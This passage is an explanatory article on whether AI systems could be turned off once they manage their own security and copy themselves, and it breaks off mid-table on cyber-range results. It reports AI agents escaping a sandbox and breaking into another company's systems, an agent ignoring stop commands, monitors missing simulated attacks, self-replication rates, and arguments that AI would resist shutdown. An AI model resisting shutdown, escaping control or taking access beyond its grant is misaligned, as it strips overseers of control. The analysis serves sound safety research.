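# Could AI systems be turned off once they manage their own cybersecurity and copy themselves?

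## What does it take to turn an AI system off?

Turning off an AI system means stopping the computers that run it, or cutting its links to the people and programs that use it. People can turn off today's systems because they control the machines, accounts and networks those systems depend on. Researchers disagree about how long that will last. Some expect that an AI that managed its own computers' security and could copy itself onto other people's computers would be very hard to stop. Others think that local measures, scarce chips or better design would keep shutdown possible.

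In July 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and in September Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested making kill switches mandatory. A kill switch is any prepared means of stopping an AI system quickly, from a software command to cutting the electricity. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told *Scientific American* in September that a factory has one big switch, but that for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality" (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*).

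### The parts of a running system

Training produces the core of an AI system, a file containing a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has this file and suitable computers can run the model. The file does nothing while it is in storage. To get answers from the model, an operator loads the weights onto specialised chips and starts a process, called inference, that takes in text and produces more text. A stored set of weights is a copy, and a set being used for inference is a running copy. A popular model has many running copies at once, each serving different people.

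The company that trained a model (its developer) need not be the company that runs it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that customers reach its Claude models through Anthropic's own interface, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud, and that the models run on three families of chips. Anthropic has since added Claude to Microsoft's cloud. A single model can therefore sit in many data centres belonging to several firms, though each firm knows which buildings are its own.

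A model by itself only outputs text, and an ordinary program around it turns that text into action. The legal scholar Perez (2026) gives the example of email in *The Law of Stop*. When someone asks a model to send an email, the model only produces a request, and the program with access to the email account sends the message. When such a program lets a model pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, the model and program together are called an agent. The program needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to accounts and services. It often runs on a different company's server from the model and connects to the model over a network.

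In some widely discussed experiments, a model produces output resisting its own shutdown. Perez points out that such output has no effect until the program executes it. Because the program is conventional software, people can stop it whatever the model produces, by revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection. His argument depends on people holding the permissions to do so, which today they normally do.

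Perez counts six places where someone can halt a running agent, and finds that none of them halts everything.

| Where people can act | What may carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions the model has already issued | The model's provider |
| The agent's access to tools | The program, which may retry or use another tool | Whoever deployed the agent |
| The server running the agent's program | The same program, if it starts again elsewhere | Whoever deployed the agent, or a cloud company |
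| The servers running the model | The agent's program, with requests to tools already sent | The model's provider |
| The chips | Chips already in use, since export controls cover buying and not running them | A chip maker or regulator |
| The electricity | Effects already produced on other machines | A utility or data centre |

### An ordinary shutdown, step by step

Most shutdowns are routine. Engineers often shut down running copies of models to install updates or free up chips, and they can use the same tools in an emergency.

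At OpenAI, an automated monitor reads the reasoning that the company's AI agents write out before they act. Fortune (2026) reported that the monitor is meant to alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Those teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are supposed to pause the training run or test immediately. Staff on duty therefore make the decision, and up to an hour can pass between detection and pause. OpenAI wants to shorten this delay, and its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues," according to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026).

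Next, an engineer with the right credentials sends a command to the software that manages the data centre's machines. This is commonly Kubernetes, a program that starts, tracks and ends other programs across many computers. Lockwood's collection of Anthropic's disclosures about its systems lists Kubernetes among the tools Anthropic uses to serve its models. Kubernetes normally replaces a program that stops, so if the engineer ends only one running copy, a new one may start a moment later. The engineer first has to set the number of copies that Kubernetes keeps running to zero.

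Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices* describes what happens next. Kubernetes sends the process a signal to finish up, waits 30 seconds by default, and then sends a second signal that ends it by force. A program can use that time to complete its work, but if it ignores the first signal, the operating system still stops it at the second. This doesn't require the model's agreement, but it does require the operating system and the management software to carry out the engineer's commands.

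If they do not obey, whoever physically controls the machines, such as data-centre staff, can disconnect the network or cut the power. This is a cruder method, and Perez notes that it may corrupt the logs that investigators would need afterwards.

Even after all this, the weights are still in storage, and the agent's program may still be running on a customer's server with valid credentials until someone at that company stops it.

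### Four meanings of "off"

People who argue about whether an AI could be turned off are often talking about different things.

The mildest way to turn an AI system off is to stop one task. In early 2026 Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is making sure AI agents behave, watched her own agent start deleting her emails in bulk. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the agent kept going even though she told it several times to stop, so she had to shut it down herself. Typing "stop" to an agent only adds to the text the model takes in. Ending the program stops the agent directly, and it worked here, although this kind of stop can't restore emails already deleted. Commercial products now offer it at several scales. Scribner describes one, sold by the software firm MuleSoft, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account.

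A larger step is to end all use of a model. On 12 June 2026, US officials called Anthropic at 1:15 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take down its most advanced models, according to people who briefed The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A written directive followed at 5:21 pm, barring all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was removing access to both models for everyone and leaving its other models available. It had done so by the next day, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A developer can evidently withdraw a model with hundreds of millions of users in about a day, even when it thinks the order is mistaken. But Anthropic evidently kept the weights,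 since it had Fable 5 back in service worldwide on 1 July.

Stopping every running copy goes further than cutting off customers, because developers also run models internally for research, testing and writing code. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test got out of their sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it), and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Withdrawing OpenAI's products from the public would not have stopped any of them. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to cover this broader sense. Its "full shutdown" included the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control, but not copies that anyone else controlled.

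The last measure is to delete every copy of the weights. Only this makes it impossible to start the model again, but people rarely propose it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop inference, terminate access, suspend a pattern of use and shut a system down, but it would also require them to preserve the weights when a stop is ordered. Preserving the weights is sensible because investigators may want to examine the model and the stop may turn out to be a mistake. Deletion is also hard to confirm, because a backup looks like any other large file. The developer of an open-weight model cannot delete every copy, because anyone can download the weights.

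Deleting every copy of an AI is much harder than stopping every running copy. People might be able to stop all the running copies even if they could never fully delete the AI, and for most emergencies that would be enough, provided no person or program started it again.

### Five conditions for a forced shutdown

A forced shutdown is one that people carry out whether or not the AI's behaviour helps them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that the usual "just switch it off" argument depends on people identifying the danger in time, tracing it to components they can reach, and interrupting it without creating a greater hazard. They add that when several instances are running, stopping one ends the activity only if the others depend on it or people can interrupt them too. Together, these points give five conditions for a forced shutdown.

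1. Notice: someone notices the danger while there is still time to act.
2. Location: they know which computers the system is running on.
3. Reach: they can get at those computers, physically or through controls that still work.
4. Completeness: they can stop every running copy before new ones start.
5. Willingness: whoever has the power to stop the system is prepared to use it.

All five conditions have to hold for the same people, or for people in contact with each other. Perez recounts that in the July break-in, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI had access to the agents, which were on its own computers, but traced the attack to them only four days later.

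When a developer runs a model in its own data centres, the conditions are normally met, and knowing the model's location is the easiest to meet. The management software has to track where everything is in order to work. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* documentation, each unit of running software receives a unique identifier and stays on its assigned machine until it ends. The most capable models also need large numbers of specialised chips, which few places have.

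Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND who has studied worst-case responses to AI, told Hall that at a local level a cut-off is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable," provided defenders know where the system is running. He called doing the same thing on a global scale almost impossible. Researchers who are far more worried about AI agree with him about the local case. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, judge that shutting down AI systems confined to data centres is relatively straightforward. They are unsure that shutdown is technically feasible for systems spread across personal computers.

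A shutdown can be complete because the people who stop running copies also control the software that starts them. Shutdown is slower when a model runs on several companies' clouds, and Scribner is right that strong systems have no single plug. But the owners of those clouds are known and can coordinate, and the June withdrawal shows that a company can manage this at least when withdrawing a model from customers. The situation would change if the AI could self-replicate, meaning that it could obtain computers and start running copies of itself on them without human help.

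A developer also has to notice that a system needs to be turned off, which is less certain. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that judgement after studying the attack. Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks that researchers had designed to be hard to catch. Scribner reports that half of them escaped detection in all ten trials, and that the monitor caught only eight every time. Real misbehaviour may well be clumsier and easier to catch. Still, a developer that owns the data centre can watch what its models do and may still miss serious misbehaviour.

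Developers must also be willing to turn a system off. They do accept some disruption. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said that it had paused AI training for two weeks, Fortune reported. Vermeer nonetheless thinks that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch," even where one is trivial to build, because a company that shuts its system down loses money and falls behind its competitors. *Can we just pull the plug?* makes the same complaint about companies and their revenue. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on why they expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki add that once hospitals, banks or power grids rely on a system, switching it off is itself harmful, so an organisation can still have the legal right and the physical means to stop it but no workable alternative.

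The severity of a failure depends on which condition fails. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides loss of control, where people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system, into cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and cases where it would be "impossible". A developer that hesitates to shut a system down because it would lose revenue can still change its mind the next day and accept the loss. But deciding to shut the system down is not enough if people don't know where its copies are running.

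## Why might people lose the ability to turn an AI off?

Two developments could make it harder to turn an AI system off. Companies may let the system manage the security of the computers it runs on, and the system may become able to run copies of itself on computers that other people own. Each would weaken some of the five conditions for a forced shutdown: notice, location, reach, completeness and willingness.

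Writers put the argument in different ways. In its fullest form it has five premises.

1. Reason: an AI system has a task or goal that a shutdown would interrupt, and it acts to prevent the interruption.
2. Security control: the system manages the logs, alerts and credentials of the computers it runs on. This threatens notice, because people learn about misbehaviour from logs and alerts. It also threatens reach, because the system could cancel the credentials that people would use to stop it.
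3. Copies: the system starts running copies on computers outside its operator's control. This threatens location and completeness, and it threatens reach as well, since those computers belong to someone else.
4. Timing: the system gets this far before people recognise the danger. This threatens notice.
5. Hesitation: the people who could still stop the system depend on it, or cannot agree to act. This threatens willingness.

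The conclusion is that people cannot force the system to stop, or cannot do it soon enough to prevent serious harm.

A forced shutdown needs all five conditions, so people lose the ability to force one if even one condition fails completely. If nobody can find some of the running copies, for instance, the shutdown fails even if nobody hesitates. In practice, the conditions are more likely to weaken by degrees, and these partial failures add up. An operator with unreliable logs and a few missing copies is less likely to succeed than an operator with only one of those problems.

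### Why the combination is worse

| | The AI runs only on computers its operator knows about | The AI also runs on computers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People manage the security | The normal case today. Staff can see what is running and stop it. | Staff can stop the copies they own. Their logs may show when the weights left and where they went. |
| The AI manages the security | Logs may be false and commands may fail, but staff can still cut the power to a known building. | Logs may not show where the copies went, and cutting the power leaves those copies running. |

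People might struggle to notice a problem with an AI that controlled its own security but had no outside copies. Once they noticed, though, they could disconnect the machines by hand, because they would know which building it was in. If an AI had outside copies but did not control security, the people running the original computers would have trustworthy records of what it had done, and they might catch the transfer of the weights while it was under way.

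An AI that managed its own cybersecurity and could also copy itself could use each ability to make up for the limits of the other. It could use its control of the logs to hide that copies had left, and those copies would survive a power cut at the original site. A copy elsewhere that still had valid credentials might even log back in and restart what the staff had stopped. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) compare such a system to a computer virus in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, and write that flipping a switch would not work "because there is no central switch to flip".

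### Where the argument came from

In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the mathematician Alan Turing said that if machines came to think better than people, people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they kept the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". He did not argue that this would fail. In another talk that year, he said that thinking machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, and would probably take control at some stage, but he didn't explain how they would stop people from turning off the power.

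People might have a working off switch but not learn in time that they should use it. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines could escape effective control without exceeding human intelligence. If a machine acts on incoming data faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the overseers to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because their bodies send them no information about their position. The machines Wiener described don't resist being turned off. In one of his examples, a bottle factory set to maximise production bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that the factory should have stopped six months earlier.

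An AI might resist being turned off because it can't pursue its goal once it is off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In the conference talk, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he deliberately chose a harmless example, a chess-playing robot, and predicted that it would resist being turned off unless its designers were very careful. His later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains why. A robot that picks whichever action leads to the most expected chess wins will give a low score to any future in which someone has unplugged it, so it will give higher scores to actions that prevent the unplugging. If it predicts that the roboticist will keep trying, killing the roboticist scores higher still, because nothing in the chess objective counts against killing. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016)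 says that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this logic, while very smart adults kept arguing against it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012. Some means, such as staying in operation, would help an agent achieve a very wide range of goals, so agents with quite different goals might all pursue them. He called this instrumental convergence. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the best-known version of the argument, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead".

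### Recent versions

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that operators might notice the danger too late. They expect a smarter-than-human AI to have a strong incentive to conceal its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, it might be running smaller, more efficient copies on stolen computers, or it might have found refuge in a rogue state's data centre. The stolen computers would be hard to find, and the rogue state might refuse to turn the system off even if everyone knew where it was.

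Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, has described a slow route and a fast one. *Couldn’t we just turn AGI off* describes the slow route. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Aguirre writes that as people build AI into more of their lives, it may become no easier to turn off than social media or the internet. He does expect capable systems to copy themselves and avoid shutdown, but the comparison doesn't depend on that, because social media became hard to turn off without copying itself.

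In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Aguirre described how people could quickly lose the ability to turn an AI off. In his scenario, an AI agent that bends rules to accomplish its goals contacts a company that rents out computing power and arranges to run there. It either pays for the service itself or uses the account of an unwitting customer. Its developer no longer controls the hardware. The AI could then spread by hacking more machines or by getting money such as Bitcoin. Aguirre said people can't unplug an AI in that position.

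At the first stage, the agent has gone unnoticed and no one knows where it is running. The developer can no longer unplug it, but the rental company can, as soon as it learns which account to close. Shutting the agent down becomes much harder if it spreads to many providers, or to machines whose owners have no staff to look for it.

### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

British Foreign Office officials once asked the researcher Oliver Sourbut whether they could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He answered by listing six kinds of properties that make any system hard to shut down, and deliberately treated motives as a separate question.

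Two of them reduce how much warning people get. Rapidity means that a system gains power or does damage faster than anyone can respond, like a flash flood. Imperceptibility means that people don't notice the system's growing power or harmful aims until it is too late, as when people a government trusted stage a coup.

A robust system keeps working when any single part fails. Sourbut's examples include decentralised insurgencies, which survive the loss of any one group. Expansion covers growth and replication. An invasive weed, for example, is easy to overlook at first and later grows in too many places to pull up. Expansion also tends to produce other properties on the list, because each copy can serve as a backup. Both robustness and expansion make it harder to find and stop every part and copy of a system.

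Defence, which affects reach, is the ability to act against people who try to disable the system, or to deter them from trying. An army is the clearest example, but Sourbut also counts legal protection and public relations. Dependence affects willingness. For example, governments hesitate to let a large bank fail because that would harm everyone who relies on it, and many of those people will also oppose the closure.

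Companies build some of these properties into their products on purpose. Software engineers try to remove single points of failure because customers want services that keep running, and companies competing for customers have an incentive to make their products indispensable. Sourbut expected the first practical difficulties to come from dependence, including people's emotional attachment to AI systems they regard as friends or partners. An AI could therefore become quite hard to turn off before it had done anything to cause this.

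### Does the AI have to want to survive?

A task that shutdown would interrupt is enough to give an AI system an incentive to stay on, even if the system places no value on its own existence. Omohundro's chess robot is one example. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) makes the same point about a chess program, which has a reason to stay on only until the game ends, because the incentive lasts as long as the task.

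Even a small chance of being shut down can give an AI an incentive to prevent it. Suppose an AI's objective gives a score of 1 for finishing a task and 0 for being shut down first, and that the AI will finish if nobody stops it. Let *p* be the chance that people shut it down if it doesn't interfere, *q* the chance that interfering would prevent the shutdown, and *c* the penalty its objective attaches to interfering. Not interfering has an expected score of 1 − *p*. Interfering has an expected score of 1 − *p* + *pq* − *c*, which is higher whenever *pq* is greater than *c*. With a 10% chance of shutdown and a 50% chance that interference works, *pq* is 0.05, so the AI would interfere if there were no penalty but not if the penalty were 0.2.

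Omohundro's robot has a penalty of zero, so even a slight risk of being unplugged gives it a reason to act. In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under his assumptions, such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. One assumption is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its consequences. This means setting *c* to zero in the arithmetic above.

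Critics of the argument mostly dispute this step. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts for the sake of argument that staying on would help an agent achieve many individual goals. He argues that the agent still might not try to stay on, because it may have other goals, such as respect for human preferences, that outweigh the benefit. Preferences can also depend on requests. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked.

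Thorstad adds that arguments about human extinction need the still stronger premise that systems would resist shutdown even if continuing to run would cause a catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would itself wreck many of the goals they might have. This second objection has less force here, because a system could be impossible to stop while doing damage well short of extinction. But his first objection applies in full, so the reason premise depends on how particular systems behave after training. Some current models have interfered with a shutdown script in experiments, but Thorstad considers this too narrow a test to settle the matter.

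Sienicki and Sienicki raise two further difficulties. Continuing to run does not always help a system achieve its objective, since the task may be finished or another system may be able to take over. And a preference for continuing has no effect if the system can do nothing to affect the shutdown, which is the case where *q* is zero in the arithmetic. Control over security and the ability to make copies both raise *q*, so the second and third premises strengthen the first.

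Designers could also try to reverse the incentive. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) examines the idea of giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down. Unlike most goals, this one would give the AI no reason to defend itself. But the paper also notes that the AI might first launch other powerful AI systems to make sure it stayed off, and people would then have to deal with those.

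The argument doesn't depend on the AI having its own reasons to spread. A person could instruct an AI to spread, or release a program built to do so, and ordinary computer worms have spread for decades without any goals. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, raised a common objection when he told the Associated Press that the OpenAI agents involved in the July break-in "did exactly what they were trained to do". He may well be right, but the argument requires only an agent that keeps working on its task. His other complaint, that the sandboxes had extremely lax security, is a stronger objection, because if copies can escape only through negligence, competent engineers can stop them.

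### Does it have to be smarter than people?

An AI could gain control of a company's security without superhuman ability, because the company may give it the job. The AI has to be good enough, or cheap enough, for the company to prefer it to human staff.

Copying takes more skill, though apparently not superhuman skill. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's Jack Clark, describes a test in which a self-replicating AI program detected about 80% of the vulnerabilities, exploited about 53% of those, and then replicated 88% of the time, with the help of ready-made tools for the last step. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 37% for the whole attack. A program that can attack many machines doesn't need a high success rate on each one. If attempts were independent, five would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. In practice they wouldn't be fully independent,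 since machines often share the same defences and a failed attack can raise an alarm.

According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Anthropic also found in its own experiments that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the numbers that make up the weights) could perform many of the separate tasks that self-replication requires. The models struggled to complete the whole process reliably, but Anthropic said that models of this size might do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that getting a small model to work on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis, and that he detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration".

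Martin's remark points to a gap in the argument, which works only if all its premises are true of the same system. A small model can run in many places, but it is less able to hide, adapt and fight off defenders. The most capable models can run in far fewer places, so defenders would have less to search. A system with the capabilities of the largest models and the mobility of the smallest may not exist. The gap could close if small models keep improving, or if small copies break into data centres and use the processors there, which Anthropic also suggested might happen.

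In the modest version of the argument, an AI of fairly ordinary ability spreads among poorly defended machines, and people can't remove all of it. In the strong version, which Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, a superhuman AI anticipates its operators' moves, hides from people who are looking for it and survives a worldwide effort to stop it. Doubts about superintelligence are a fair objection to the strong version but don't affect the modest one. A small model spreading across a test network is weak evidence that any AI could survive a determined response by governments and cloud companies. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Reuters that nobody yet knows how likely autonomous spread is: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed."

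### What would count against the premises

By definition, a system that has stopped running can't finish its task. Nearly everything else in the argument is a prediction about trained AI systems or about companies, and evidence could overturn it.

The premise that AI systems would have a reason to resist shutdown would look weak if capable agents consistently accepted shutdown across many different settings, even when they had an unfinished task and a real opportunity to interfere. This is hard to establish because a system that was hiding its plans, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, would also behave well in tests.

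Tests of ability avoid part of this problem. If researchers instruct an AI to copy itself onto well-defended computers in a realistic test and it fails, it probably can't escape, whatever its goals, unless it failed on purpose. Repeated failures by newer and stronger models would be strong evidence against the premise that an AI could escape by copying itself. So would proof that useful copies can run only on chips whose owners reliably notice unauthorised use.

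Researchers can test whether monitors would catch an escape in time by planting escape attempts and recording how many are caught while there is still time to act. Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 40 deliberately difficult attacks, and the results supported the pessimists. The evidence on whether companies would hesitate to turn an AI off is more mixed. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and Anthropic withdrew its best models in June. Both companies accepted real setbacks, although Anthropic was acting on a government order. Neither had to switch off a system that hospitals or power grids could not do without.

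The security premise depends on choices that operators have not yet made. An operator could keep the logs, the most powerful credentials and the network controls on separate machines that the AI has no permission to change. The premise would then be false for that operator, however capable the AI became, unless it broke into those machines.

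## What changes when an AI manages its own cybersecurity?

Cybersecurity is the work of deciding who may use a computer system, keeping everyone else out, and repairing the damage when that fails. Security staff manage the logins, records and software needed to force a shutdown. If an AI takes over this work on the computers it runs on, it also takes over the tools people would need to shut it down, whether or not anyone intended that.

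### Six jobs and the power each one carries

| Job | Power over a shutdown | What people can no longer check for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing credentials | Deciding who can log in to give a stop command, and cancelling anyone's access | Whether the list of valid accounts and keys is complete |
| Patching software | Changing almost any program, including those that carry out a stop command | Whether an update does only what its description says |
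| Keeping logs | Deciding what record people see of the system's actions | Whether anything happened that the logs leave out |
| Watching for intruders | Deciding which events reach a person as alerts | Whether the dismissed alerts were harmless |
| Responding to attacks | Locking accounts, blocking connections and isolating machines, including those of staff | Whether the person on a locked account was an attacker |
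| Holding backups | Bringing back what people have stopped or deleted | How many backups exist, and what is in them |

Managing credentials gives an AI the most direct power, because people who can't log in can't give commands. Patching also gives it power, which is easier to overlook. A patch is a change to a program that repairs a flaw, and whoever installs patches needs permission to alter nearly all the software on a machine. A badly made patch could break the stop command, and people might not find out until they tried to use it.

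An operator can recover more easily from a wrongly dismissed alert than from unreliable logs. An engineer who suspects that an AI wrongly dismissed an alert can check the logs, but if the AI also keeps those logs, the engineer has no independent record to check.

After shutting an agent down, a company could accidentally bring it back by restoring a backup. Companies often rebuild their systems from backups after a serious incident, and a backup from last week contains last week's programs and passwords. If those include the agent's program and a working credential, restoring the systems also restores the agent.

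### When the owner looks like an intruder

If an AI defender decides who counts as an intruder, its defences can keep out the owners too. Security software checks each request against rules about the account, the machine, the time and the account's usual behaviour. These checks don't establish who owns the company. An emergency shutdown fits the rules badly. An engineer who seldom logs in might use a very powerful account at three in the morning to end hundreds of programs at once and cancel the credentials of the company's own defenders. Criminals with an administrator's stolen password do much the same before they demand a ransom.

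Banks run into a mild form of this problem when their fraud software freezes the card of a customer who is on holiday. The customer can ring the bank and reach someone with the authority to overrule the software. If the software also controlled which calls got through, it could block the customer from reaching that person.

Ordinary good judgement could lead an AI to lock out its owner. Suppose that for every genuine emergency shutdown, a company suffers 50 attacks in which someone uses a stolen administrator's account to try to stop its systems. If the attackers' commands look identical to the real one, an AI that refuses them all will be right 50 times out of 51, or about 98% of the time, but its one mistake will be refusing the real shutdown. The AI doesn't need any reason to avoid being turned off, so the argument's security premise can cause trouble even where its premise about the AI's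 reasons is false.

An AI told to obey its owner needs a way to distinguish the owner from attackers who claim to be the owner, such as a digital signature that only the owner's key can produce. But some computer has to store a record of which key belongs to the owner, and whoever can edit that record decides whom the AI treats as its owner. Adding a second check on the record raises the same question about who controls that check, so the chain of checks has to end in something the AI can't change.

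Human administrators can cause the same difficulty. In 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his superiors the passwords to a network he ran because he thought they weren't entitled to them. The network kept working, but nobody else could administer it until Childs, by then in jail, gave the passwords to the mayor. The city could not have arrested an AI system that withheld them.

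### Control that people hand over and control that an AI takes

A company may hand over its security to an AI agent by granting it permissions a few at a time, for sensible commercial reasons. The company knows it has done this and can reverse the decision as long as someone there still controls the agent's permissions.

An AI could also take control that nobody gave it. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, which the AI evaluation organisation METR reviewed, lists nine ways a model might do serious harm. One is self-exfiltration, in which a model gets its own weights out of the developer's computers. Another is a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model keeps running inside the developer's own systems without permission. In that case, staff would be mistaken about who controls their machines and would have to discover this before they could start to regain control.

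An AI that manages its own cybersecurity can gain more control than people gave it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), warns that AI agents bring a risk of privilege escalation, where a program with limited permissions obtains greater ones. An agent whose job is issuing credentials could issue itself one with greater permissions. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

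### How much of this work AI already does

AI already does much of the reading and sorting of security warnings. *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that reviewed 9,967 cloud security warnings marked as high severity and changed the grade of 75% of them, mostly downwards. About half of its verdicts relied on evidence from beyond the flagged item. That is good practice, since a flaw matters less on a machine that outsiders can't reach. But a person checking such a verdict would have to repeat the wider investigation, and the agent changed nearly 7,500 grades.

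AI developers also automate the monitoring of their own systems. OpenAI has a monitor that reads agents' reasoning. One of Anthropic's risk reports covers automatic monitoring of the company's internal use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and monitoring of proposed code changes.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) plans to build a "Cyber Shield" of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The agents would do this "without necessarily needing human intervention", Computer Weekly reported. The plan still requires that individual organisations control the agents that take part, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

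The NCSC's main reason is speed. It said that attackers with AI can already cut the search for targets and flaws from weeks to minutes, which leaves defenders less time to notice and respond. There are also far more flaws to fix, because AI is good at finding them. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, describes many that AI found in the software inside connected devices. In November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

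Attackers were slower to take advantage than many people expected. As late as September, security experts had not seen attacks rise in step with the number of patches. By 24 November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, although it said none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks warn that security teams will have to reorganise to handle the work (Jones, 2026, *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*). A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that human experts cannot simply substitute for the new tools, so organisations will need access to the tools just to meet a basic standard of defence. It also raises the question of how Britain can avoid becoming dependent on the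 companies that supply them.

Defenders have good reasons to hold back from automation. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers can automate more freely than defenders. Attackers get a clear signal when an attack works, while defenders often get none when a defence does. Defenders also act on live systems, so a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the very disruption they were trying to prevent. Because a mistake can do so much harm, Chismon wrote, a human has to weigh each action and answer for it. The NCSC suggests judging any proposed automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By these criteria, summarising reports on new threats for a human analyst would be a good candidate for automation, but cancelling administrators' accounts would be a poor one, especially if the people who could reverse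 it had just lost their access.

Official advice is equally cautious. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from five countries, tells organisations to plan for what could go wrong and to monitor their agents continuously. The NCSC's summary, reprinted in New Business, advises starting small and using agents only for low-risk tasks. Companies that follow this advice will not hand over all six jobs at once, but the growing number of flaws will give them a reason to hand over a little more each year.

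### What current models can do to a defended network

The strongest public evidence about what an AI could take for itself comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a much harder range.

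AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy cyber range with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak route planted for models to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its defences. The corporate, management and research systems each have a separate directory of accounts. The network also has a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that looks for attacks.

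Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on the company's systems. AISI told it to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research division's built-in administrator and let it choose the method. This goal makes the study relevant to shutdown because this kind of administrator can create accounts, cancel other people's, and change the software on the division's machines.

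| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
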